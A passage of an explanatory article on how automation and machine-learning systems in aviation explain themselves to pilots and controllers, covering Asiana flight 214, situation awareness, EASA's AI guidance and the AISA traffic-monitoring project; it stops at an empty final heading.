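# Explaining machine-learning behaviour to operators: situation awareness, questions and answers between people and AI-based systems

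## Operators, automation and the questions they ask

An operator is a trained person who uses or supervises a technical system during live work, such as an airline pilot or an air traffic controller. Operators increasingly work with AI-based systems, in which engineers built at least one component using machine learning or another AI technique. Often even the engineers cannot tell by inspecting such a component why it produced a particular output. Researchers have tried to help operators understand these systems through displays that show what the system is doing, explanations of single outputs, and systems that answer operators' questions and ask them questions in return. Pilots had the same underlying problem in the 1980s with automation that followed only rules people had written.

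Earl Wiener, a pilot and human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, studied crews as they moved to "glass cockpits", where computer-driven screens replaced most of the dials and a computer could fly much of the route. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

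Pilots asked three questions about the automation: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what is it going to do next? Later writers credit these questions to Wiener but disagree about the wording and the year. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, gives these three and cites a 1988 work. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, cites a 1989 report by Wiener and Renwick Curry, adds a fourth question (how did I get here?) and remarks that pilots still ask such questions today. The questions call for different kinds of information. A label on a screen may be enough to answer what the automation is doing. Explaining why requires the logic behind the label, and saying what it will do next requires a prediction, which depends on the aircraft and the weather as much as on the software.

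Even the label can be ambiguous. On the autopilot that Sherry and colleagues analysed, the same display text could mean a climb that would stop at the assigned altitude or one that would continue away from it.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on interviews, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies to describe what happens when these questions go unanswered. They call the result an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the crew did not expect. Crews usually noticed the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, for instance when the aircraft flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the potential for surprise greatest when a system acts without an immediately preceding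 command, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

All of those conditions were present at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, when a Boeing 777 approaching in good visibility struck the seawall in front of its runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

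The pilot flying was a captain still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing. The aircraft was too high. He selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster, expecting it to reduce thrust. But less than a minute earlier he had set the autopilot's altitude to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was below that, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. None of the three pilots noticed that this override had switched the autothrottle, which sets engine power, to a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

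At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct speed for landing, but it was slowing and its engines were at idle. It was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on its path. By 90 feet its speed had fallen to 110 knots, according to the NTSB. The crew tried to climb away, but the aircraft no longer had the performance to do so.

*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports an explanation from William Bramble, one of the investigators, of why nobody added power. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed after his override, and that in any case a "wake-up" feature would keep the aircraft above a minimum safe speed. The feature existed but did not work in HOLD. The belief led the crew to watch the airspeed less, as people tend to do when they think a machine is controlling a value. The instructor took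 about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24.

The NTSB's phrase "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic" is fair, but this was not the only cause of the accident. The investigators also listed a badly managed descent, fatigue, nonstandard communication, thin training in visual approaches and too little supervision by the instructor. Two details bear on how to explain automation to the people who use it. The cockpit display showed the mode for ten seconds, which answered the question "what is it doing now", but none of the three pilots took it in. A ground instructor also told investigators that he had warned a class that included the pilot who was flying about this exception, so an accurate explanation given once in a classroom was not enough. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) therefore asked the US aviation regulator for better training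 in the autothrottle's logic and guidance on making such interfaces more intuitive.

### Situation awareness, mental models, trust and reliance

Human-factors researchers would say that the crew had lost situation awareness. The standard account, published in 1995, is that of Endsley, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. It has three levels, which Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, name as perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of the current situation and projection of future status. Flight 214 at 500 feet supplies an example of each:

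- Perception would have been seeing that the speed was dropping and that the mode display read HOLD.
- Comprehension would have been putting those facts together with the idle engines and grasping that nothing was controlling the speed.
- Projection would have been foreseeing that the aircraft would soon be too slow and too low to climb away.

A pilot can read every number on a display correctly and still not understand the situation, so accurate displays don't guarantee situation awareness. Endsley identifies attention and working memory as the limits on it. Researchers can measure how much of the situation a person is aware of, for example by freezing a simulator and quizzing the pilot. AI researchers also use "situational awareness" for a language model's knowledge of itself and of being tested, which is a different subject.

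Situation awareness concerns the present flight. It rests on a mental model, a more lasting internal account of how a system works, which a person uses to predict and interpret what the system does. Barshi and colleagues point out that this model is always a simplification. Designers leave most of the machine's detail out of the displays and manuals, the pilot simplifies further, and the resulting model decays with time and breaks down under fatigue and stress. Pilots also form much of the model on the job. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60 percent of the participating pilots did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight system until they had flown it in service for about three months.

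Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output or leaving a task to it. An operator can easily have one without the other, and understanding the system does not necessarily lead to either.

Suppose an air traffic control unit acquires a tool that proposes a landing order for arriving aircraft. Anna helped to test it, can predict its proposals and knows that it does badly in strong winds. On a windy evening she has a good mental model of the tool but does not trust it, so she does the work by hand. Ben is new and trusts the tool, which he thinks is superb, but he could not say how it ranks the aircraft. He does not use it either, because the unit makes newcomers practise without it. In the busiest hour of the day, Carla relies on the tool without understanding how it works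 or having much faith in the results. She accepts every proposal because she has no time to work out an order herself.

Real people's attitudes to automation can be more muddled than Carla's. The air-safety magazine HindSight (2014) describes people who do not quite trust automation yet sometimes expect it to know more than it does, and gives Asiana Flight 214 as its example.

An explanation might therefore change what operators say about a system without changing what they do with it, or the reverse. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. An experimenter can only tell them apart by including both correct and wrong advice. More trust does not in itself improve reliance. On flight 214, for example, slightly less trust would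 have helped.

### When behaviour is learned from data

The Asiana pilot misunderstood a rule that engineers had written and an instructor could teach. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, in which a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, also involved such a rule. Barshi and colleagues explain that pulling back on the control column stopped the trim motor if the autopilot was wrongly trimming the nose down, but not if MCAS was doing it. A pilot who could not tell which of the two was at work could not predict the result, although it was entirely predictable to the designer. As a remedy, they propose comparing a formal model of the machine with a model of what the user believes, during design, to find where the two conflict.

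Machine learning undermines the designer's half of that comparison. A training procedure adjusts numerical parameters, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a body of examples. A given output need not correspond to any written rule. Engineers may be able to inspect every parameter and still be unable to answer "why is it doing that?" in terms a pilot could use. The system may also behave differently in conditions unlike its training examples, and no mode label lights up when it meets them.

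Explanations of a machine-learning component usually have to be computed, and two kinds are common in the field. For example, when an aircraft is five miles from the runway, an imaginary tool estimates the chance that the crew will have to abandon the landing. Its estimates average 20 percent, but for one flight it gives 80 percent and issues a warning.

A feature-importance explanation gives each input a score for how much it contributed to that one output. Here the scores might be 35 percentage points for excess height, 15 for a tailwind and 10 for excess speed, which add up to the rise from 20 to 80 percent. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, if the aircraft had been 400 feet lower, with everything else the same, the estimate would have been 30 percent and the tool would have given no warning.

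The scores and the counterfactual both answer "why", but each leaves something out. The scores rank the inputs without showing how much an input would have had to change to alter the output. The counterfactual does show that, but there are usually several to choose from (flying 20 knots slower might have done as well), and someone has to decide which one the operator sees. Both describe the tool rather than the world. If tailwinds in the training data happened to coincide with one awkward runway, the tool might score the wind highly even though the runway caused the trouble. Explanations also differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect what produced the output, and even a tidy set of scores can be wrong about the model. Neither kind of explanation, on its own, shows the operator what the system will do next.

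### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic answer to the objection that operators do not need to understand a system if it is good enough. The paper is about industrial process control, with examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, usually the rare and difficult interventions. Because the system does everything else, the operator loses the practice those interventions require.

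Bainbridge points out that manual control skills deteriorate without use, so operators who were once skilled may lose that skill if they only watch while the automation does the work. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. They also forget how the process works if they don't use that knowledge. Finally, they need a feel for the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

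Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Monitoring is harder still if the computer is there because it decides better than a person can. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because the person has no sound basis for checking the computer's decisions.

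These claims rest more on argument than on measurement, and strong evidence of lost skills was slow to appear. In *Transition to Glass*, Wiener, Chute and Moses (1999) studied pilots moving to the 757 at Continental Airlines. They found much worry about losing flying skills, but knew of only one study, from 1995, that had shown a significant loss of manual skill in crews of automated aircraft. Flight 214 is consistent with a loss of manual skill. Asiana's policy stressed full use of automation, and the NTSB judged that with more manual flying in training, the pilot would most likely have recognised the decaying speed and added power. This is an informed judgement, but it concerns only one pilot.

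Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and criteria, and at a pace, that they can follow, even where this is not the most efficient method technically. This now reads like a specification for explainable systems. Few designers of machine-learning systems would accept the loss of efficiency, and most keep the efficient method and try to add the explanation afterwards.

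In *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit*, Lee (1989) built on a proposal by Wiener and imagined crews asking the aircraft's computers why they had arrived at various options, and suggesting alternatives for the computers to evaluate. Lee expected this dialogue to keep pilots active and teach them how the systems worked.

Asking a question also takes time, and Woods and Sarter observed that the burden of dealing with an automated system tends to peak when its users are least able to take it on. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. In the last 700 feet of flight 214's descent, the crew were prompting the tower for a landing clearance, running a checklist and trying to slow a steep descent. They would have had to fit a question in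 among those tasks, and they had no reason to ask one because they believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed.

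## What European aviation guidance asks of AI-based systems

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's technical rules for aviation. Its Concept Paper on machine learning contains the most detailed official description of a system that explains itself to operators. Several of the paper's objectives resemble the dialogue between crew and computer that Lee imagined in 1989, but EASA also wants the computer to be able to raise a disagreement itself.

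EASA published Issue 02 of *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. Its numbered objectives set out what an applicant (the company seeking approval for a system) should do. Many come with an "anticipated means of compliance", which is EASA's early idea of how a company might satisfy the objective. The guidance is not binding by itself. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives and says it is not yet definitive.

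### Levels of authority

EASA classifies systems by how they share work and authority with the operator, whom it calls the end user.

| Level | Who does what | EASA's example | What the operator needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The system improves the information a person works from | Better detection of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond what existing design guidance covers |
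| 1B, assistance | The system suggests and the person decides | An assistant that offers the best diversion | Enough to judge the suggestion |
| 2A, cooperation | The system does tasks fixed in advance, to help the person reach their own goal | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for an approach | What it decided or did, and enough of the reasons to work alongside it |
| 2B, collaboration | Person and system pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with one pilot | Enough to negotiate over a plan |
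| 3A, more autonomous | The system works independently and the person overrides it when necessary | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B, fully autonomous | There is no operator | Fully autonomous flights | Nothing |

How much a pilot and an AI-based system need to communicate depends on whether the system is 2A or 2B. Suppose a 2A system sets the flaps and lowers the landing gear during an approach. The system is working toward the pilot's goal, and the pilot knows beforehand which tasks it will do, so it only needs to report each action briefly and leave time for a veto. EASA writes that communication is "not a paramount capability" for cooperation (2A) and that the pilot and the system need no shared vision.

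A virtual co-pilot has no such fixed list of tasks. The pilot might tell it to take over the radio halfway through a flight. Both then have to keep track of who is answering the controllers and what the controllers have said. If the pilot wants to divert to one airport and the system recommends another, each needs access to the facts behind the other's plan. Under 2B, the pilot and the system have to work these things out during the flight, whereas under 2A the designers decided most of them beforehand.

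Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, also places the critical threshold just above level 2A. Up to that level, AI is arguably just more automation, but a system that takes initiative and negotiates is unlike anything in today's civil cockpits.

### What the system should be able to do

EASA wrote its teaming objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, with level 2B in mind. Under HF-01, the system should build a situation representation, the machine counterpart of situation awareness. This representation covers the environment, the system itself and the operator's state, and the system uses it to project the near future. Under HF-02, the system should also use it to reinforce the operator's awareness, selecting what matters for the phase of flight and the current task, since a person does not need every parameter that a computer can monitor. The aim of HF-03 is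 shared situation awareness.

Under the means of compliance for HF-03, the applicant should ensure that the shared picture "reflects that of the end user" and that the system can modify its own picture when the operator asks. This is useful when operators know things that sensors do not detect, as they often do, but it can be dangerous when operators are wrong. The crew of Asiana flight 214 believed that the autothrottle was controlling their speed, and a system that adopted their belief would have discarded the information that it was not. It would be safer to store the operator's belief alongside the system's own estimate and draw attention to the conflict, but EASA does not specify this.

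HF-04 carries over the "two man rule", under which a second person cross-checks certain decisions before anyone acts on them. When procedures call for such validation, the system should request it from the operator, early enough for the operator to intervene and through a channel that is free at the time. EASA points out that cross-checking catches errors and also keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. This partly addresses Bainbridge's worry about operators who lose their feel for the process. The benefit depends on the operator actually checking, and a busy controller can approve a request without thinking, as Carla did with landing orders.

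Three objectives deal with disagreement and diagnosis:

- In complex but normal situations, the system should recognise that the operator's strategy is not the best available and argue for a better one (HF-05). EASA's reason is cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress fixes on one solution and stops considering others. The system should express the alternatives in operational terms such as time, workload and miles flown. The operator may reject them, and the system has to act on the rejection.
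- In complex and abnormal situations, the system should identify the problem and its root cause, and share a strategy for resolving it along with the expected consequences (HF-06). If a system issues clearances to aircraft by voice, for example, it should be able to work out that a dead transmitter has kept its messages from going out. It should also take in arguments from the operator.
- When its plan and the operator's conflict, the system should be able to propose alternatives and support its position (HF-08), which includes choosing what information to present and how.

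These objectives are demanding. The means of compliance for HF-05 has the system propose an alternative whenever its solution differs from the operator's, and sets no minimum for how much better the alternative must be. In a busy sector, the operator could receive many suggestions for small improvements, each of which takes time to read and refuse. For HF-06, the system must also determine whether it is "functioning but providing inappropriate output". This is harder than detecting a dead transmitter, because a machine-learning component may produce a wrong answer with high confidence in an unusual situation, and then nothing inside it signals a fault.

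HF-09 lets the system change the division of tasks, or accept a change, during the operation. The change may be large, such as handing over the radio for the rest of the flight, or small, such as asking the system to run a single check while the pilot is talking. EASA adds that each party needs to know the other's level of situation awareness, so changing the division of tasks depends on HF-01 to HF-03 working properly.

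Objectives HF-10 to HF-15 apply only "if spoken natural language is used". The system should then acknowledge what the operator intends (HF-10), detect and resolve possible misunderstandings and misinterpretations (HF-11 to HF-13), avoid speaking while people are talking or busy (HF-14), and give information about its own capabilities and limits (HF-15). EASA distinguishes misunderstanding, where the listener fails to recover the literal message, from misinterpretation, where the listener fills gaps in the message in a way the speaker did not intend. HF-15 exists because a human-like voice can lead people to expect too much of the system. Further objectives cover fixed phraseology, gestures and a means of switching speech off, since cockpits are noisy and stress alters how people talk.

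EASA names conversational interfaces and visualisations as ways to reinforce situation awareness, so it does not require conversation. It also warns that free-form speech leaves more room for error than fixed phraseology.

### What an explanation should contain, and when it should come

EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from operational explainability, which gives the operator usable information about how the system reached a result. Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 concern the operator.

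The applicant first identifies which of the outputs that matter to a task need explaining (EXP-10). Explanations should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and relevant (EXP-12). EASA considers an explanation relevant if its receiver can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. It might contain the system's goal, the assumptions and context of its training, its reasoning and the weight of each factor, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-off between safety and cost, and the source of its data. For the imaginary tool that warned of an abandoned landing, the feature-importance scores would cover only the weights. A pilot might learn more from the data source, for instance if the tool had taken its tailwind from a forecast when the aircraft's own sensors showed no tailwind.

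The level of detail of an explanation should depend on the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and the operator's trust in the system (EXP-13), and operators should be able to adjust it where the system allows customisation (EXP-14). Short explanations for urgent moments and fuller ones for quiet moments are sensible. The advice on trust is more doubtful. EASA reasons that an operator who trusts the system might accept less detail, while a distrustful one might want more. This is a plausible description of what people ask for, but as a design rule it would give the least information to people who trust a system too much, who are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong.

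EXP-15 says that the crew should receive information before an action that affects the conduct of the flight. EASA's example is a system that can lower the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft performs. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, so the explanation can come afterwards. Operators also receive some explanations before the flight, in training. EASA calls this "latent explainability" because operators draw on it later to interpret the system for themselves. The ground instructor's warning to the Asiana pilot's class was an example.

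Under EXP-16, operators should be able to get an explanation, or more detail on one, upon request. This is the closest EASA comes to requiring a system that answers questions, but a button that opens a second page of reasons would satisfy it. The system would not have to let operators ask what it would do if the wind changed, or ask follow-up questions.

In a single sentence, objective EXP-17, EASA asks the applicant to ensure that the explanation is valid for each relevant output, but it offers no means of compliance. For machine learning, this is the largest gap in the list of objectives. An applicant could meet every objective from EXP-11 to EXP-16 with an explanation that is clear, brief, adjustable and timely but does not accurately reflect what the model did, and an operator would have no way of telling.

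EXP-18 and EXP-19 deal with the limits of the system. Earlier objectives require the system to monitor whether its inputs lie within its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is specified to work, and to monitor the level of confidence in its outputs. Under EXP-18, training should give operators procedures for responding when this monitoring detects a problem. Under EXP-19, operators should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. For a learned component, this information serves as something like the missing mode label. It may be more useful to a pilot than any list of weights because it shows when to stop relying on the system, although it does not explain why the system produced an output.

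### Could a company show that its system detects poor decisions?

Under Objective HF-07, the system should detect poor decision-making by the operator in a time-critical situation, alert the operator and assist. EASA suggests recognising such situations from the phase of flight, the rate at which the operator uses the controls, or stress in the operator's voice. The system should then work out where the operator's decision will lead, find a better option and communicate it in time for the operator to act.

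A company could test parts of this in a simulator, such as whether the system recognises an emergency and how many seconds its alert leaves for a response. It is harder to test whether the system recognises a poor decision. EASA acknowledges that one can judge a decision only by the information available to the person who made it, and that a single imperfect decision often does no harm because later ones correct it. It does not specify who decides which decisions were poor, and it sets no acceptable rate for false alerts or for poor decisions the system may miss.

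The applicant would have to supply all of that. It could, for example, record crews in simulated emergencies and have experienced pilots rate their decisions. The raters would see only what the crew could have known and would not know how the flight ended, since a bad outcome makes any decision look worse. If the raters disagreed, the applicant would have no standard to test the detector against. If they agreed, it could run the detector on new recordings, count its errors, and then compare crews who had the alerts with crews who did not.

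Even a good detector might raise mostly false alerts. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 100 time-critical decisions is poor, and that the system flags 90 percent of the poor decisions and 5 percent of the sound ones. In 1,000 decisions, it would flag 9 of the 10 poor ones and about 50 of the 990 sound ones. Only about 15 percent of its alerts would be correct, and each of the others would interrupt a pilot who was handling an emergency correctly. Waiting for more evidence would reduce the false alerts but leave less time to act on the true ones.

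Some cases are much easier to test. At 500 feet, flight 214 was descending far too fast with its engines at idle, and it would be simple to test a rule that flags any crew continuing an approach in that state. But that rule would be an ordinary alert about the aircraft, with no machine learning and no assessment of anybody's judgement. HF-07 would add most in cases where experts may well disagree, such as a choice between two diversion airports when fuel is running down and the weather is uncertain. EASA should ask companies for a list of named errors in named situations, because a company could plausibly show compliance for such a list but not for poor decision-making in general.

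### Guidance, proposals and binding rules

Certification specification CS 25.1302 already requires designers of large aeroplanes to reduce crew errors and to help crews manage those that still occur. EASA regards it as an adequate starting point for level 1. Air traffic controllers have no equivalent protection, because the EU regulation on air traffic management, 2017/373, does not require equipment designers to consider human factors. The new objectives therefore have much less existing regulation to build on in control centres.

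Guidance can still become binding on a single company. In its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two AI concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are extra requirements for products that existing specifications do not adequately cover.

General rules are at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which, according to EASA's summary, proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation ran until 10 February 2026. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation site, the draft covers levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. One provision, DS.AI.170, groups operational explainability, shared situation awareness, changes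 in task allocation and error management under human-centred design. The draft specifications thus include the main themes of the objectives in the 2024 concept paper.

The first proposal is generic. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring the framework into the regulations of each aviation domain. EASA's terms of reference for the work cover rules on air traffic management, aerodromes, and the licensing of pilots and controllers, among others. A status paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities lists the first proposal but not a second.

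The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of the European approach. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, it said that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority and cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. Better explanations would not resolve this objection, because it applies to any system at level 2, where the system itself carries out some decisions.

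EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge) and level 3. On 5 December 2026, EASA's consultation page still listed it as a proposed issue. The HF and EXP numbers used here are from Issue 02.

The draft renames the part that Issue 02 calls "human factors for AI" to "human-centred design", according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters. For level 3, the draft introduces remote oversight, in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate system emulates the human overseer. Slides by David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show overreliance moving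 from the ethics assessment to the human-factors objectives. It fits better there because interface design and training affect it directly.

### The AI Act and a broader set of requirements

Two articles of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, overlap with EASA's objectives. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret and use the output properly, and to come with instructions that describe their capabilities and limits. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

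EASA goes further than both articles, neither of which gives the operator a right to explanations on request during live work or calls for the system to share its picture of the situation. HF-05 and HF-07 also provide for the machine to check people, while the Act only provides for people to check the machine. On delegated oversight, however, the concept paper may require less than the Act. According to mefby, EASA intends delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14, but that article is about oversight by "natural persons", and it is hard to see how a second piece of software qualifies.

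As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for both articles to apply, with a further year for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Neither timetable sets a compliance date for makers of cockpit systems, because the two articles do not apply to such equipment directly. Manufacturers' obligations will come from detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules.

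Kirwan, who works at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness, starting from the work of design teams rather than from certification. The requirements use EASA's levels but also cover matters that equipment regulators tend to leave out, such as staff competence, wellbeing and the practices of the organisation that buys the system. Kirwan argues that these affect whether people accept a system and whether they detect its errors. Kirwan is also more pessimistic about training than EASA's idea of latent explainability would suggest, arguing that no amount of theory will let pilots follow such a system's reasoning unless it also provides explanations.

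The requirements came out of HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, and Kirwan applied them to three of its prototypes. One directs a lone pilot's attention to the right instruments after a sudden shock, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. Another helps a crew choose a new destination based on runway length, fuel and passengers' connections. The third takes over repetitive tasks in a remotely operated control tower and can act unless the controller vetoes it. Kirwan concluded that the requirements suit designs with different levels of maturity and autonomy, and that the design teams found them acceptable. This is evidence that designers can work with the requirements, but trials with operators are needed to find out whether systems that meet them are safer.

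The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems but does not ban large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Kirwan, however, states that the Act currently rules them out in safety-critical systems because they make things up. If it did, most recent work on conversational explainers would be of no use to European aviation. According to mefby, proposed Issue 03 explicitly includes language models in its scope, with strict limits on how critical their function may be.

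## How an AI system builds a representation of the situation

Whatever a system tells an operator about the flight or the traffic comes from its situation representation. EASA chose this term over "situation awareness" "to avoid personification of AI", and the two differ in practice. An engineer can print out everything in a representation, but researchers have to question a pilot to find out what the pilot has noticed. A pilot who has understood a warning will usually act on it, while a value can be stored in a computer's memory without affecting any output. The usage is hard to maintain, and EASA itself later asks for a system that can modify "its individual situation awareness".

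### From sensor reports to a forecast

In air traffic control, software can build the representation in three stages, which correspond roughly to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection.

An AI system that tracks aircraft starts with sensor data. Radar measures an aircraft's position every few seconds, and the aircraft's transponder replies with its identity and altitude. Every report contains small errors, and reports from different sensors arrive at different times. Tracking software therefore predicts where each known aircraft should be, matches each new report to a prediction, and combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. Suppose the software predicts that an aircraft is 40.0 nautical miles from a crossing, and radar puts it at 40.3. If radar errors are typically twice as large as prediction errors, the standard formula gives the radar report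 a fifth of the weight, and the estimate becomes 40.06 miles. The result is a tracked object, which is a record of one aircraft's callsign, position, altitude, speed and time of last update. If the software matches a report to the wrong aircraft, the error carries through to every later stage.

The software then relates these objects to rules and goals. It can determine whether an altitude of 33,000 feet is right only by comparing it with the altitude the controller has assigned, or the one at which the aircraft must leave the sector (the block of airspace the controller is responsible for). For example, suppose an aircraft is 24 miles from the edge of the sector, flying towards it at 8 miles per minute, and must climb another 2,000 feet before it gets there. It has three minutes, so it needs to climb at about 670 feet per minute. If it is climbing at 500 feet per minute, the software can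 warn that it will leave the sector too low.

Finally, the software projects each track forward, using either the flight plan, the wind and the aircraft's performance, or a model trained on past flights. Small errors grow the further ahead it projects. If the estimated speed is wrong by 20 knots, the predicted position is wrong by 1.7 nautical miles after 5 minutes and by 5 nautical miles after 15.

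### Two aircraft on crossing paths

Two aircraft are flying at the same level at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles per minute, on paths that cross at right angles. The first is 40 miles from the crossing and the second is 44. The controller has to keep them at least 5 miles apart.

After t minutes, they have 40 − 8t and 44 − 8t miles left to the crossing. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance d between them is given by:

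d² = (40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)²

The distance d between the aircraft is smallest after 5.25 minutes, when 8t is halfway between 40 and 44. The first aircraft is then 2 miles past the crossing and the second is 2 miles short of it, so they are √8, or about 2.8, miles apart. Setting d to 5 shows that they lose separation about 4.9 minutes from now and regain it about 44 seconds later, at about 5.6 minutes.

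This forecast assumes that both speeds are exactly right. If both aircraft are flying 20 knots faster, they still pass 2.8 miles apart, about 13 seconds earlier. Errors in opposite directions matter much more. If the first aircraft is flying at 500 knots and the second at 460, their closest approach is 5.3 miles and they never lose separation. If those speeds are swapped, they pass less than 0.4 miles apart. So if each speed is uncertain by 20 knots either way, the forecast ranges from a near collision to no conflict. If the uncertainty is only 10 knots, the closest approach ranges from 1.6 to 4.1 miles, which is a conflict in every case.

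The forecast can also be a probability. The aircraft stay 5 miles apart only if the first is about 35 knots faster than the second. If the speed errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 knots, the chance of losing separation is about 99 percent. With a standard deviation of 20 knots, it is about 89 percent, although the best single estimate is still 2.8 miles.

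*Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that computes the closest approach for pairs of aircraft up to 15 minutes ahead. It reports a conflict if two aircraft will pass within 5 miles and 1,000 feet, and a "situation of interest" if within 10 miles and 1,000 feet. The tool counts 1,000 feet of height as equivalent to 5 miles, because a vertical gap of 500 feet is only 0.08 nautical miles and would look alarmingly small beside horizontal distances. Pérez-Castán and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the predicted trajectories limits how far ahead such a tool is useful, since worse predictions produce more false and missed alerts.

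### The AISA project

AISA, a European research project that ran from June 2020 to November 2022, built a representation of this kind for en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports. The University of Zagreb led the project, which was part of SESAR, the EU's programme for modernising air traffic management.

The representation is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a flight and the level the controller has assigned to it. *Creating an ATC knowledge graph in support of the artificial situational awareness* (Schrefl, Neumayr and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it. They took most of the vocabulary from existing standards for exchanging aviation data. The standards left out much that controllers use, including local procedures, agreements with neighbouring control centres and the performance of each aircraft type, so the team interviewed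 controllers and watched them work to find out what to add. They accepted that the graph would never be as rich as a controller's mental model. The system checks the form of data before adding them to the graph, for instance that a flight level is a number and not text. It then creates a new graph for each moment of the traffic.

The team wrote rules that query the graph. One finds aircraft less than two minutes from the edge of the sector, which the controller should hand over to the next sector. Another does the climb calculation described above. Three machine-learning modules predict trajectories, conflicts and the complexity of the traffic. Their outputs go back into the graph with details of the modules' training data and past performance, so the rules can check the modules as well as the aircraft. Schrefl and colleagues divide the work according to Endsley's definition: sensors supply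 perception, the graph supplies meaning and machine learning supplies projection.

This design makes part of the system easy to explain. When the system uses a rule to determine that an aircraft will leave the sector too low, it can list the facts and arithmetic behind that result. When the conflict module predicts a conflict, the system can identify the module as the source of the prediction but cannot show how the module reached it.

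The team automated 46 of the 57 monitoring tasks it had defined. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publishing research results, the system took about 5 seconds to process one traffic picture, similar to the time between updates on a controller's screen. It did not yet run in real time, so the researchers tested it on recorded traffic.

### AISA compared with controllers

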